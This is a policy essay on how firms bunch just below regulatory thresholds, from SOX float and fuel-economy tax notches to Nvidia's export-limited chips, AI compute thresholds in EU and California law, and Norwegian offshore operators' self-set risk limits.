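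After the law, the probability that an exempt company would still be under $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Across the whole sample, that probability was 77%.

Companies used several methods to stay under the threshold, some of which changed the business. Exempt companies with floats of at least $45 million, which were closest to the threshold, cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4% and became more likely to pay cash to shareholders.

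Other methods affected only the timing. The SEC's test used a company's float on one day, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, bad news as a share of exempt companies' good and bad announcements rose by about 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from an overall average of 22%. This result comes from only 175 company-quarters, so the exact size is uncertain. Exempt companies were also about 5 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings than a year earlier, though this result is statistically weak. Their earnings then recovered unusually strongly in the third quarter, as one would expect if managers had shifted profits past the test date.

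Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, measured the bunching directly, using about 161,000 yearly float figures that companies reported between 1993 and 2015. He sorted them into bands $1 million wide, left out the region from $66 million to $83 million, and fitted a curve to the rest. For the years after 2003, the curve predicted 1,334 observations between $66 million and $75 million, and he found 257 more than that, an excess of about 19%. He found no bunching at $75 million before 2003, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the excess.

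The curve predicts roughly 148 observations per $1 million band, and 257 divided by 148 is about 1.7, so companies near the line cut their float by an average of about $1.7 million. With some further assumptions, Dharmapala calculates that they behaved as if complying would cost them a net total of $4 million to $6 million over the following years. If investors had valued the auditor's check enough, some companies just under $75 million would have tried to get above it, and the bunching could have been on that side instead.

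The real data are less tidy than the invented table. In Dharmapala's basic estimate, the number of companies missing above the line is much smaller than the number of extra companies below it, and he needs the pre-2003 figures to reconcile the two.

Investors might not mind if managers were only avoiding a wasteful audit. Managers might also have wanted to avoid scrutiny for their own benefit, but in the published version of their study, Gao and colleagues found no evidence that companies stayed small to protect the private benefits insiders get from control. Dharmapala's result also held when he excluded the companies where such benefits were probably largest.

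Gao and colleagues leave open whether the exemption was good for society. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that it saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, while misreporting about internal controls cost $719 million. Companies worked to keep the exemption despite this net loss to the public, perhaps because every exempt company gets the savings, while the losses from bad controls may fall mainly on a few that did not expect them.

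None of the methods companies used to stay under $75 million made their accounts more reliable. Cutting investment was a real change, but probably a harmful one, and releasing bad news before the test date was just a way to avoid the rule.

### Cars at the edge of a tax band

The American Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps, or notches. A manufacturer owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or better, $1,000 on a car just below that, $1,300 on one just below 21.5, and more at lower ratings. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that car makers adjusted ratings precisely enough to just qualify for a lower tax. They found a similar response to the fuel-economy labels on new cars, which round the rating to a whole number. The only gain there is a better-looking label, so a notch that affects only presentation can still lead car makers to modify their cars.

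Some of this engineering saves fuel, but the tax savings don't match the fuel saved. Over 100,000 miles, improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 20 gallons and cuts its maker's tax by $1,000. Improving one from 21.6 to 22.4 saves about 165 gallons but doesn't reduce the tax, because the car stays between the same two lines. A manufacturer may also be able to raise a car's rating in the official test without an equal improvement on the road, and the public then saves even less fuel for the tax revenue it loses.

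### Chilean food with less sugar

Chile requires a warning label on food whose concentration of sugar or calories exceeds a fixed limit. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, found that shoppers moved from labeled to unlabeled products, mostly when the label corrected a mistaken belief that a product was healthy. Manufacturers reformulated many products, and those products bunched at the limits.

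Barahona and colleagues estimated the labels' benefit with a model in which shoppers choose food and manufacturers choose prices and recipes. The labels raised consumer welfare by an amount worth 1.8% of what people spent, and the manufacturers' responses made the gain larger. A follow-up paper, *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), found that people's sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Its previous version, *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (2024), attributes the fall to both healthier choices and new recipes.

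This is the clearest public gain among the four cases. Manufacturers could avoid the label only by lowering the concentration of sugar or calories, which was close to what the regulator wanted. But some of the response may be less useful than it looks. A recipe that moves from slightly above the limit to slightly below it loses very little sugar, and the manufacturer has no reason to go further. Manufacturers also have no reason to change a very sweet product that can't get near the limit, and they can replace sugar with something the label doesn't cover. The fall in intake is therefore better evidence of a benefit than the bunching, because it measures what people consumed.

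### When a maximum becomes a target

In all four cases, firms wanted to stay on one side of a cutoff and stopped just short of it. A published maximum might also lead firms that would otherwise have stayed well below it to move closer.

Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, looked for this effect in the American credit card market of the 1980s. Most card issuers faced a state limit on the interest rate they could charge, and well over half charged exactly the limit. That alone doesn't prove much, because the limit may simply have been holding rates down. A lender that would like to charge 22% will charge 18% if that is the limit. But if competition would have pushed the rate down to 15%, a lender charging 18% is charging more than it could in a competitive market.

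A lender can charge a high rate only if its rivals do the same. Agreeing on a rate would be illegal, but lenders can collude tacitly, with each keeping its rate high because it expects the others to. To do this, they need a number that everyone will think of without discussing it, which economists call a focal point. The legal maximum rate was an obvious candidate.

Knittel and Stango's statistical model separates lenders whose rates the limit held down from lenders that colluded at a limit above the competitive rate. They conclude that tacit collusion at such limits was common in the early 1980s. By the end of the decade, the card market had become more national, and collusion was harder to sustain. The results in their 2001 working paper fit this explanation, since collusion was more likely in states where fewer lenders controlled the market and less likely where the limit was higher.

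Other evidence is mixed. The Knowledge Problem blog post *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes a study of weekly gasoline prices in eight eastern Canadian cities from 1999 to 2007. Price ceilings in the Atlantic provinces were associated with higher prices than in the cities in Ontario and Quebec. The researchers suggested that the ceilings had become focal points, but they lacked the firm-level data needed to confirm collusion.

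Laboratory experiments haven't found that price ceilings encourage collusion. *Collusion through price ceilings?* tested markets designed to make collusion as likely as possible, because earlier experiments might have missed the effect by making collusion too difficult. Collusion was still as rare with a ceiling as without one. Lenders that compete for years have more time to learn each other's habits than people in an experiment do, which might explain the difference. But a published maximum clearly doesn't lead everyone below it to move up to it.

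If a regulator published a maximum acceptable risk from AI, companies below it might accept more risk even without colluding. A lender that raises its rate loses customers unless its rivals follow, but a developer that relaxes its safeguards saves money whatever its rivals do. In the cost model described earlier, the developer's main reasons not to relax them are criticism and any share of the harm it expects to bear. An official maximum could weaken the criticism, because a company at the maximum could answer that the government considers its risk acceptable. This would matter most for companies that public pressure would otherwise have kept below the maximum. For companies that would otherwise have exceeded it, the maximum would still be an improvement if the regulator could enforce it.

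### What makes bunching large

First, a larger jump in costs gives more firms a reason to stay below the threshold. In the invented example, a duty that costs $100,000 makes staying small worthwhile for firms that would otherwise have had up to about 104 employees, and one that costs $200,000 raises that figure to about 109. The French data show the same pattern, with a larger break at 50 employees than at ten, where the rules are milder. A jump is also effectively larger if a firm cannot easily reverse it. An American company that crossed $75 million for one day could face years of extra duties, so it had good reason to avoid crossing even briefly.

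Adjusting also has to cost a firm much less than the duty would. Bunching in Chile varied widely between types of food, which the 2025 study finds consistent with differences in the cost of changing recipes. A firm's distance from the threshold matters for the same reason. A company with a float of $70 million can stay under the threshold by paying a dividend, while one with a natural float of $140 million would have to shrink by almost half.

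Finally, the firm needs to know and control what its number will be on the day it is measured. A food manufacturer can set its recipe exactly, but a company cannot set its share price. Dharmapala found two peaks in the number of firms below $75 million, one right at the line and a larger one between $69 million and $71 million, which he explains as a safety margin in case the share price rose unexpectedly before the test. If measurement is noisy, firms spread out below the line, and a researcher who looks only for a sharp peak may miss much of the response.

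A regulator may find it hard to check a number that a firm knows exactly. French firms reported exact headcounts on their tax returns, and some of those were false. Weak checking can therefore produce a very sharp peak at 49, because writing 49 on a form is easier than running a business with 49 people.

These conditions determine how many firms respond, but whether anyone else benefits depends mostly on what the number measures. Sugar is part of the harm that Chile wanted to reduce, so the cheapest legal way to avoid the label also reduced some of the harm. Public float is a convenient measure of a company's size, and a company can lower it without improving its accounts. Training compute, which lawmakers chose as a simple first filter for dangerous abilities, is more like public float than sugar.

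## Have AI developers and chip makers designed around published numbers?

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has repeatedly built chips to fit under US export limits and has been open about it. It is much harder to tell whether AI developers limit their training runs to stay under a compute threshold, because most don't publish how much compute they use.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a license to sell advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing speed of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, according to the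 law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022). Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

BIS scores a chip's processing by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The processing limit was 4,800, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion, for a score of 4,992, and its interconnect ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the interconnect limit. The chip reached both limits, so Nvidia could no longer sell it freely in China.

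Nvidia replaced the A100 in China with the A800. Its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, while its other main specifications were the same or nearly so. The A800 still scored 4,992, but it needed no license because its interconnect speed was below the limit. Nvidia did the same with its faster H100. The Chinese version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, but Nvidia had cut its interconnect from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

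The rule also covered chips that a buyer could program to reach the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* quoted an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the threshold. This statement is direct evidence that Nvidia designed the chip around the limit, so no statistics are needed to infer it.

BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a guide to the revised rules by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Nvidia had met the legal limit while giving up relatively little of the training capability that the limit was meant to control.

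### BIS changes the metric

BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the interconnect limit and added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip now needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse, if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) notes that BIS had recognized the flaws in its thresholds and revised them substantially within a year.

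BIS worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, Export Compliance Daily reported, so it wanted a lower processing limit. But a limit of 1,600 on its own would have covered gaming chips and discontinued models, CSET explains. So BIS also used density, which separates newer, more efficient chips from old ones. It also treated chips differently if their makers had not "designed or marketed" them for data centers, which officials judge partly from a company's advertising.

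Chips a little below these limits fell into a second band. Exporters of these chips had to notify BIS, which would decide within 25 days whether to require a license, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. A data center chip fell into this band if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

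Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. By its widely reported specifications, it scored 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and had a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. It therefore needed neither a license nor a notification. The table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
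|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No license | License |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No license | No license |

The interconnect column shows that the designs closely followed the metric. Nvidia cut the interconnect while BIS was limiting it and restored it to 900 once BIS stopped. The rewritten rule still reduced processing performance. The H20 has only about 15% of the H800's processing score, which is a serious handicap for training but less of one for running finished models, where memory and interconnect matter more.

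### From limits to case-by-case approval

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license, as would any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia later regained access to the Chinese market by negotiating rather than by redesigning the chip. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

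In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. The government was now willing to approve a chip whose processing score, about the same as the H800's, was more than three times the 2022 limit. The published limit still determined who needed a license, but it was no longer a good guide to whether BIS would grant one.

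Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. In November, it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. China's own restrictions also impeded shipments, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

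Chinese companies have other ways around the limits. In 2023, CSET pointed out that they could still rent advanced chips through cloud providers. BIS did not issue an interim rule on access through overseas data centers until November 16, 2026. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, some companies ignored the threshold.

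Chip export rules create nearly ideal conditions for designing around a number. Nvidia knows a chip's exact specifications and can make a weaker version of an existing product fairly cheaply, and the threshold decided whether it could sell to a huge market at all. Developers have less to gain from avoiding a compute threshold in AI law, which brings duties and some expense but doesn't stop them from selling their models.

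### Where the compute thresholds apply

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which weakens the incentive to stop just short of it. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below it does. According to the Commission's guidelines, providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

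California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Its $500 million revenue test includes affiliates, so a company cannot escape the law's heavier duties by moving its model into a small subsidiary. But a well-funded startup with few customers could train an enormous model and still avoid those duties. The largest developers have revenues many times higher than $500 million, so only the compute threshold could matter to them. Once a developer has trained one model above 10^26, the company is already covered, so keeping its next model below the threshold has little benefit.

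The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, so does the modified version, and the company takes on the corresponding duties. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

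For large models, the one-third limit can exceed the EU's threshold for an entire model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a company could use nearly 1.3 × 10^25 to modify it and stay under the limit. A company that couldn't estimate Llama's training compute would face a limit almost four times lower, which gives companies a good reason to estimate it.

### Do models cluster below the thresholds?

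A developer can control its training compute quite precisely, so it would know before training how much to reduce it to stay under a threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so Meta could have stayed under 10^25 operations by stopping at about 4.1 trillion tokens, but it used more than 15 trillion.

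The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it gives a figure for 25 of them. Six of those 25 are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including models from Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. If developers were avoiding the 10^25 threshold, few models should be just above it. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch can't rule out that they are above it.

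This is weak evidence against early avoidance. Epoch was searching for models above the threshold, so its list is a poor guide to how many are just below. Epoch also had to use its judgment to include one of the six, Inflection-2.5. The developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch assumed a higher figure because the model outperformed its predecessor. More importantly, the list stops in mid-2025, just before the EU's duties began. Companies had known about the threshold since late 2023 and might have anticipated it, but the list mostly shows what they did before it imposed any duties on them.

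There is no visible cluster below California's threshold of 10^26 either. The highest estimate under it on the list is 6.4 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The first model above the threshold in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Claude Opus 4 may also be above it, but Epoch's estimate ranges from half to twice the threshold.

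There is even less evidence since then. In a 2026 overview, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but that reflects developers' secrecy more than the size of their training runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Even if that guess were ten times too high, the model would be above the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer at this scale would have to cut its training run by more than 90% to avoid the law, and would probably lose far more from having a worse model than it would save on compliance.

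Comparing the number of models above a threshold with forecasts could in principle reveal avoidance, but the forecast ranges are too wide to show whether five developers held back. In 2025, Epoch projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

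### How large are the errors?

Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and cut it to 0.9 × 10^25 to avoid the EU's threshold. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1.2, so a researcher would need estimates with an error considerably smaller than that to detect the cut.

*Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database, grades each estimate by confidence. Even the best grade allows the estimate to be off by a factor of three in either direction. The table shows what each grade means for a model estimated at exactly 10^25.

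| Epoch's confidence grade | Possible error (90% interval) | Range for an estimate of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

The error range of a "likely" estimate at the EU's threshold thus reaches California's. Measured in ratios, the error in the best grade of estimate is more than five times the size of the cut in the example. Averaging over thousands of models might overcome this error, but there are only a few dozen. By comparison, Dharmapala's study of companies near the $75 million line had about 161,000 self-reported figures.

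When a developer reveals very little, Epoch estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

This method is especially unsuitable for detecting avoidance. It assumes that models with similar scores needed similar compute, but a developer avoiding the threshold would try to get the same scores with less. The more it succeeded, the more the method would overestimate its compute, so the model would appear to be above the threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on an answer.

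Even a perfect estimate might not match the legal figure. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately, while the EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers may also struggle to calculate the EU's figure, because they often discard much of the synthetic data they generate, and it isn't obvious how to divide the compute between the data they keep and the data they discard.

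### Other reasons to train with less

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's figures would put it below 10^26. This could be a case of avoidance, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an explanation unrelated to regulation.

Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, as for post-training, which refines it afterward. Around September 2024, they found new post-training methods for reasoning that achieved the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and match the original model's performance. Applying the new methods to a larger model would have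 taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch analyst who believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

This explanation is much more convincing than avoidance. A saving of $180 million is probably far larger than the cost of publishing a framework and some reports. The timing also makes avoidance of SB 53 less likely, because the governor signed it after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI could have foreseen a threshold of 10^26, which had appeared in a 2023 executive order, but the government had revoked that order by then.

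Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to interpret. A distilled model is cheaper to run, so a developer has a commercial reason to make one, but it can also have strong abilities with little training compute of its own. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, are probably below 10^25. The EU partly addresses this by adding the original model's compute to the total, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Distillation would then offer little legal advantage in Europe if the developer reports the larger model honestly.

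These commercial reasons would lead developers to use less compute in general, but not to stop at 9 × 10^24 rather than 1.2 × 10^25. So if an excess of models appeared just below a threshold only after the duties began, it would be hard to explain without avoidance. Public estimates of compute are too rough to show whether there is such an excess.

No published study appears to measure whether developers avoid compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that developers could escape duties under the AI Act by using techniques that improve a model while conserving training compute, but it doesn't document anyone doing so. Developers also have less reason than Nvidia to disclose that they are designing around a threshold, because they can sell a model on either side of it. Nvidia had to assure customers and officials that the A800 was legal to sell.

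### What a compute threshold misses

Reasoning models also make compute a worse measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Developers now get improvements from synthetic data and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. They also update models so often that it can be unclear when a new model begins.

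The thresholds do not count inference compute, the extra computing done when a model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute rules and found none that attached a duty to it. A developer could train a model with just under 10^25 operations, let it work much longer on each answer, and offer customers abilities that once required a model above the threshold. Observers could not distinguish a developer doing this to avoid regulation from one following the industry's commercial trend toward more inference compute.

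Regulators also have no independent technical way to confirm that a developer's compute figure is accurate or that it has disclosed every relevant training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer might therefore exceed a threshold but report a figure below it, just as some French companies with more than 49 employees underreport their headcount. It might not have to lie, because estimates based on chip-hours depend on how fast the chips are assumed to run. Training chips typically run at 30% to 50% of their top speed, and assuming 50% instead of 30% makes the total two-thirds higher.

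Erben and colleagues still think compute is the best measure to use before a model is released. Developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it at least in principle, and it directs attention to the companies with the most resources. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. Over time, a fixed threshold catches more and more models as compute gets cheaper, and it misses smaller models that have become capable.

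If avoidance occurs, it is more likely among mid-sized developers near the 10^25 threshold than among the leading companies. Developers that release their models under free and open-source licenses have the most to gain from staying below it. The EU exempts them from keeping technical documentation and giving it to regulators on request, but above the threshold they lose that exemption and take on the duties for systemic risk as well. Other providers must record their training compute even when they are below the threshold, so the EU's AI Office could request those figures and look for bunching just under it. The office would have the least information about open-source developers, because the exemption covers those records.

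## What happens when companies must set their own safety limits?

Oil companies operating off Norway have had to set their own risk limits since 1991. This makes them a closer precedent for AI developers than French employers or Nvidia, which could only adapt to a number someone else had set. Nearly all of the oil companies chose the same figures and kept them for more than 20 years, while their platforms became far safer.

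### The Norwegian rule

In 1980 the floating accommodation rig Alexander Kielland lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. The next year, Norway's petroleum regulator issued design guidelines with a numeric limit. The limit covered nine types of accident that could disable a platform's main safety functions, such as keeping a route to the lifeboats open, according to *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation by the consultancy Proactima for the regulator. The yearly probability had to be below 1 in 10,000 for each type and below 1 in 1,000 for all nine together.

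In 1991 the Norwegian regulator, now called Havtil, began requiring each operator (the company that runs a field) to set its own risk acceptance criteria. The EU's Code of Practice for AI borrows this idea. Havtil's current rule, *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, requires criteria for the people on a facility (including groups that face particular risk), the loss of main safety functions, acute pollution, and damage to third parties.

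Operators compare these upper limits with the results of their risk analyses. The rule gives no figure for any of the four, but the guidance says operators must always consider reducing risk further, even if already within their limits, and can't use a risk calculation to set aside a specific safety requirement.

Operators usually state the limit on risk to people as a fatal accident rate (FAR), the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Some instead use one person's annual probability of death, which equals the FAR multiplied by the hours that person is exposed each year, divided by 100 million. Someone who spends a third of the year on a platform is there for about 2,900 hours, so at a FAR of 10 their annual probability of death is about 1 in 3,400.

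### The same number for 20 years

*Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* (Vinnem, 2021), a report by the consultancy Preventor, found that nearly every Norwegian operator had chosen the same limit on average risk for people on production platforms, a fatal accident rate below 10. For the most exposed groups, most companies had chosen a limit of 20 and one had chosen 25. None had changed its general limit in more than 20 years.

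Over that time, the risk fell by almost a factor of ten. Production platforms had two fatal accidents from 2001 to 2020, compared with 13 deaths in the 20 years before. These numbers are too small to show a precise trend, and they leave out the rare disasters that account for most of the risk on a platform. But an estimate that includes major accidents puts the FAR on production platforms at slightly over 1, and the worldwide average is also closer to 1 than to 10.

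People spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production platforms in 2020, counting time off duty. At a FAR of 10, that would mean five or six deaths a year. (Vinnem's report says one death every two years, but that corresponds to a FAR of about 1.) At 2020 staffing levels, the industry's limit would therefore have allowed more than 100 deaths over two decades in which the industry had two fatal accidents.

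Vinnem writes that nobody paid attention to this growing mismatch. The regulator had been working on other parts of risk management, such as the barriers that stop a leak from becoming a fire. In 2013, an expert group told the government that neither the rules nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of companies' risk analyses, and it recommended giving the criteria much more weight. Vinnem, a member of that group, saw no concrete step toward changing the rules until the 2020 evaluation.

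It is harder to explain why the companies all chose the same number. The credit card lenders who charged the legal maximum had a number in the law to converge on, but Norwegian law specified no FAR. Abrahamsen and colleagues say that companies typically base the level on past practice. Havtil's guidance also encourages operators in the same area to cooperate on principles so that their criteria are comparable. A newcomer could therefore copy the usual figure without defending it. Most of today's operators arrived after 2005, when Norway introduced a scheme to attract more companies, and they brought a stronger focus on costs.

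### Why a company would keep a lax limit

Vinnem suggests that companies set high limits in case they later want to build an unconventional platform that protects its crew less well than current designs do, or that would be expensive to make equally safe. Vinnem presents this as an assumption about their motives, not as something they have admitted, but it fits the figures well.

Officials at the regulator came to a similar view. In a presentation for the regulator, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, Ersdal says that "weak" criteria are the right choice for a business and that companies largely use risk analyses for "trivial" verification of limits they clearly meet. The presentation draws on the two consultants' reports, so it isn't independent support for everything in them. But the regulator had already complained about trivial verification in its brief for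 the 2020 evaluation.

Abrahamsen and colleagues write that the limits on risk to personnel formally apply while engineers are designing a platform, but influence very few decisions because they are so generous that the calculated risk seldom comes near them. Analyses also often arrive after engineers have made the main choices, so the analyst confirms that a finished design is acceptable.

Companies' shared interest in avoiding a large Arctic spill hasn't led them to propose strict limits, Vinnem finds. Such a spill in the Barents Sea could lead politicians to restrict or even close the whole Norwegian industry, yet the risk of pollution in northern waters looks no lower than in the North Sea. Each company would pay for its own precautions, while all of them would benefit from avoiding the political reaction.

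### Abrahamsen and Aven's argument

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, use expected utility theory to argue that companies shouldn't set these limits. In this theory, a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Their later report with Proactima sets out the reasoning in words, and it comes down to five steps:

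1. An operator chooses the option that is best for itself.
2. An accident also harms people outside the company, and the operator doesn't count all of that harm.
3. The operator therefore wants to spend less on reducing risk than society would want it to.
4. A risk acceptance criterion is absolute. If a design fails it, the operator has to make the design safer whatever the cost, so the operator avoids any criterion that would force it to spend more than it wants to.
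5. Criteria set by operators will therefore generally be laxer than society would choose. If there are to be criteria, the authorities should set them.

Suppose a major accident on a new platform would cost society $1 billion, of which the operator would bear $400 million. The operator can choose among three designs. Each total is the cost of the safety measures plus the expected loss from an accident.

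| Design | Chance of a major accident | Safety measures ($ million) | Operator's total ($ million) | Society's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Improved | 4% | 30 | 46 | 70 |
| Safest | 1% | 65 | 69 | 75 |

The operator prefers the basic design, while society prefers the improved one. If the operator has to state a limit, it will choose 10% or higher, because a limit of 4% would make it spend $30 million to reduce its own expected losses by $24 million. It would choose the improved design on its own only if it bore more than half the cost of an accident.

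Now suppose the company bears $600 million. The improved design costs it $54 million and the basic one $60 million, so it builds the improved design without any rule. But it still has no reason to state a limit of 4%, because a limit of 10% costs it no more and leaves it free to change its plans. This case seems closer to what happened in Norway, where companies ran platforms that were much safer than their limits required. A lax limit is therefore poor evidence that a company is careless, because a careful company would choose one too.

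The second and third steps of the argument are hard to dispute for offshore oil, where a blowout can pollute a coast that the operator doesn't own. The fourth is less certain because it leaves out any benefit from a strict limit, such as a better reputation or more discipline within the company. Norwegian operators apparently didn't find those benefits large enough to act on, but companies in an industry whose limits attracted more public attention might.

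The fifth step also needs a regulator that can choose a better limit. In the example, a 1% limit would raise society's total cost from $70 million to $75 million, which is still better than the operator's choice. But if the safest design cost $95 million, a 1% limit would bring the total to $105 million, slightly worse than having no limit. Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge that authorities that can't foresee the consequences of an ambitious limit will avoid one, so their limits may be lax as well.

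### Limits that did change designs

The regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 for losing a main safety function has had more effect than the companies' own limits on risk to personnel. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that safety engineers use it in arguments with project managers, who are under pressure to finish a platform cheaply. The engineers can warn that a less robust design might later fail the explosion analysis, which leads to safer choices before anyone has calculated the risk. Vinnem agrees that the regulator's design limits have in practice been the strictest for new platforms for many years.

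Norway also has some fixed technical requirements that a company can't use a risk analysis to avoid. For example, every facility under the petroleum rules must have a large firewater system and free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity. These requirements protect crews even if the company's own limit would allow a much more dangerous platform.

Even the regulator's limit leaves analysts a lot of discretion. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of an operator deciding whether to protect risers, the pipes that carry oil and gas up to a platform, against a fire on the sea. The analyst estimates the risk from one riser using past leaks and multiplies it by the number of risers. If each riser adds 0.15 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of losing a main safety function, six risers add 0.9 in 10,000, which is within the limit, and seven add 1.05, which exceeds it. In effect, the limit requires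 fire protection only on platforms with seven or more risers.

A manager who sees only the final probability may not realize that the analyst's assumptions have largely settled whether to accept a fire that could stop some of the crew from reaching the lifeboats. Abrahamsen and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as a main safety function and even about what a probability of 1 in 10,000 means here. An AI company that published a probability of catastrophe would face a worse version of this problem, because it would have far fewer past failures to count.

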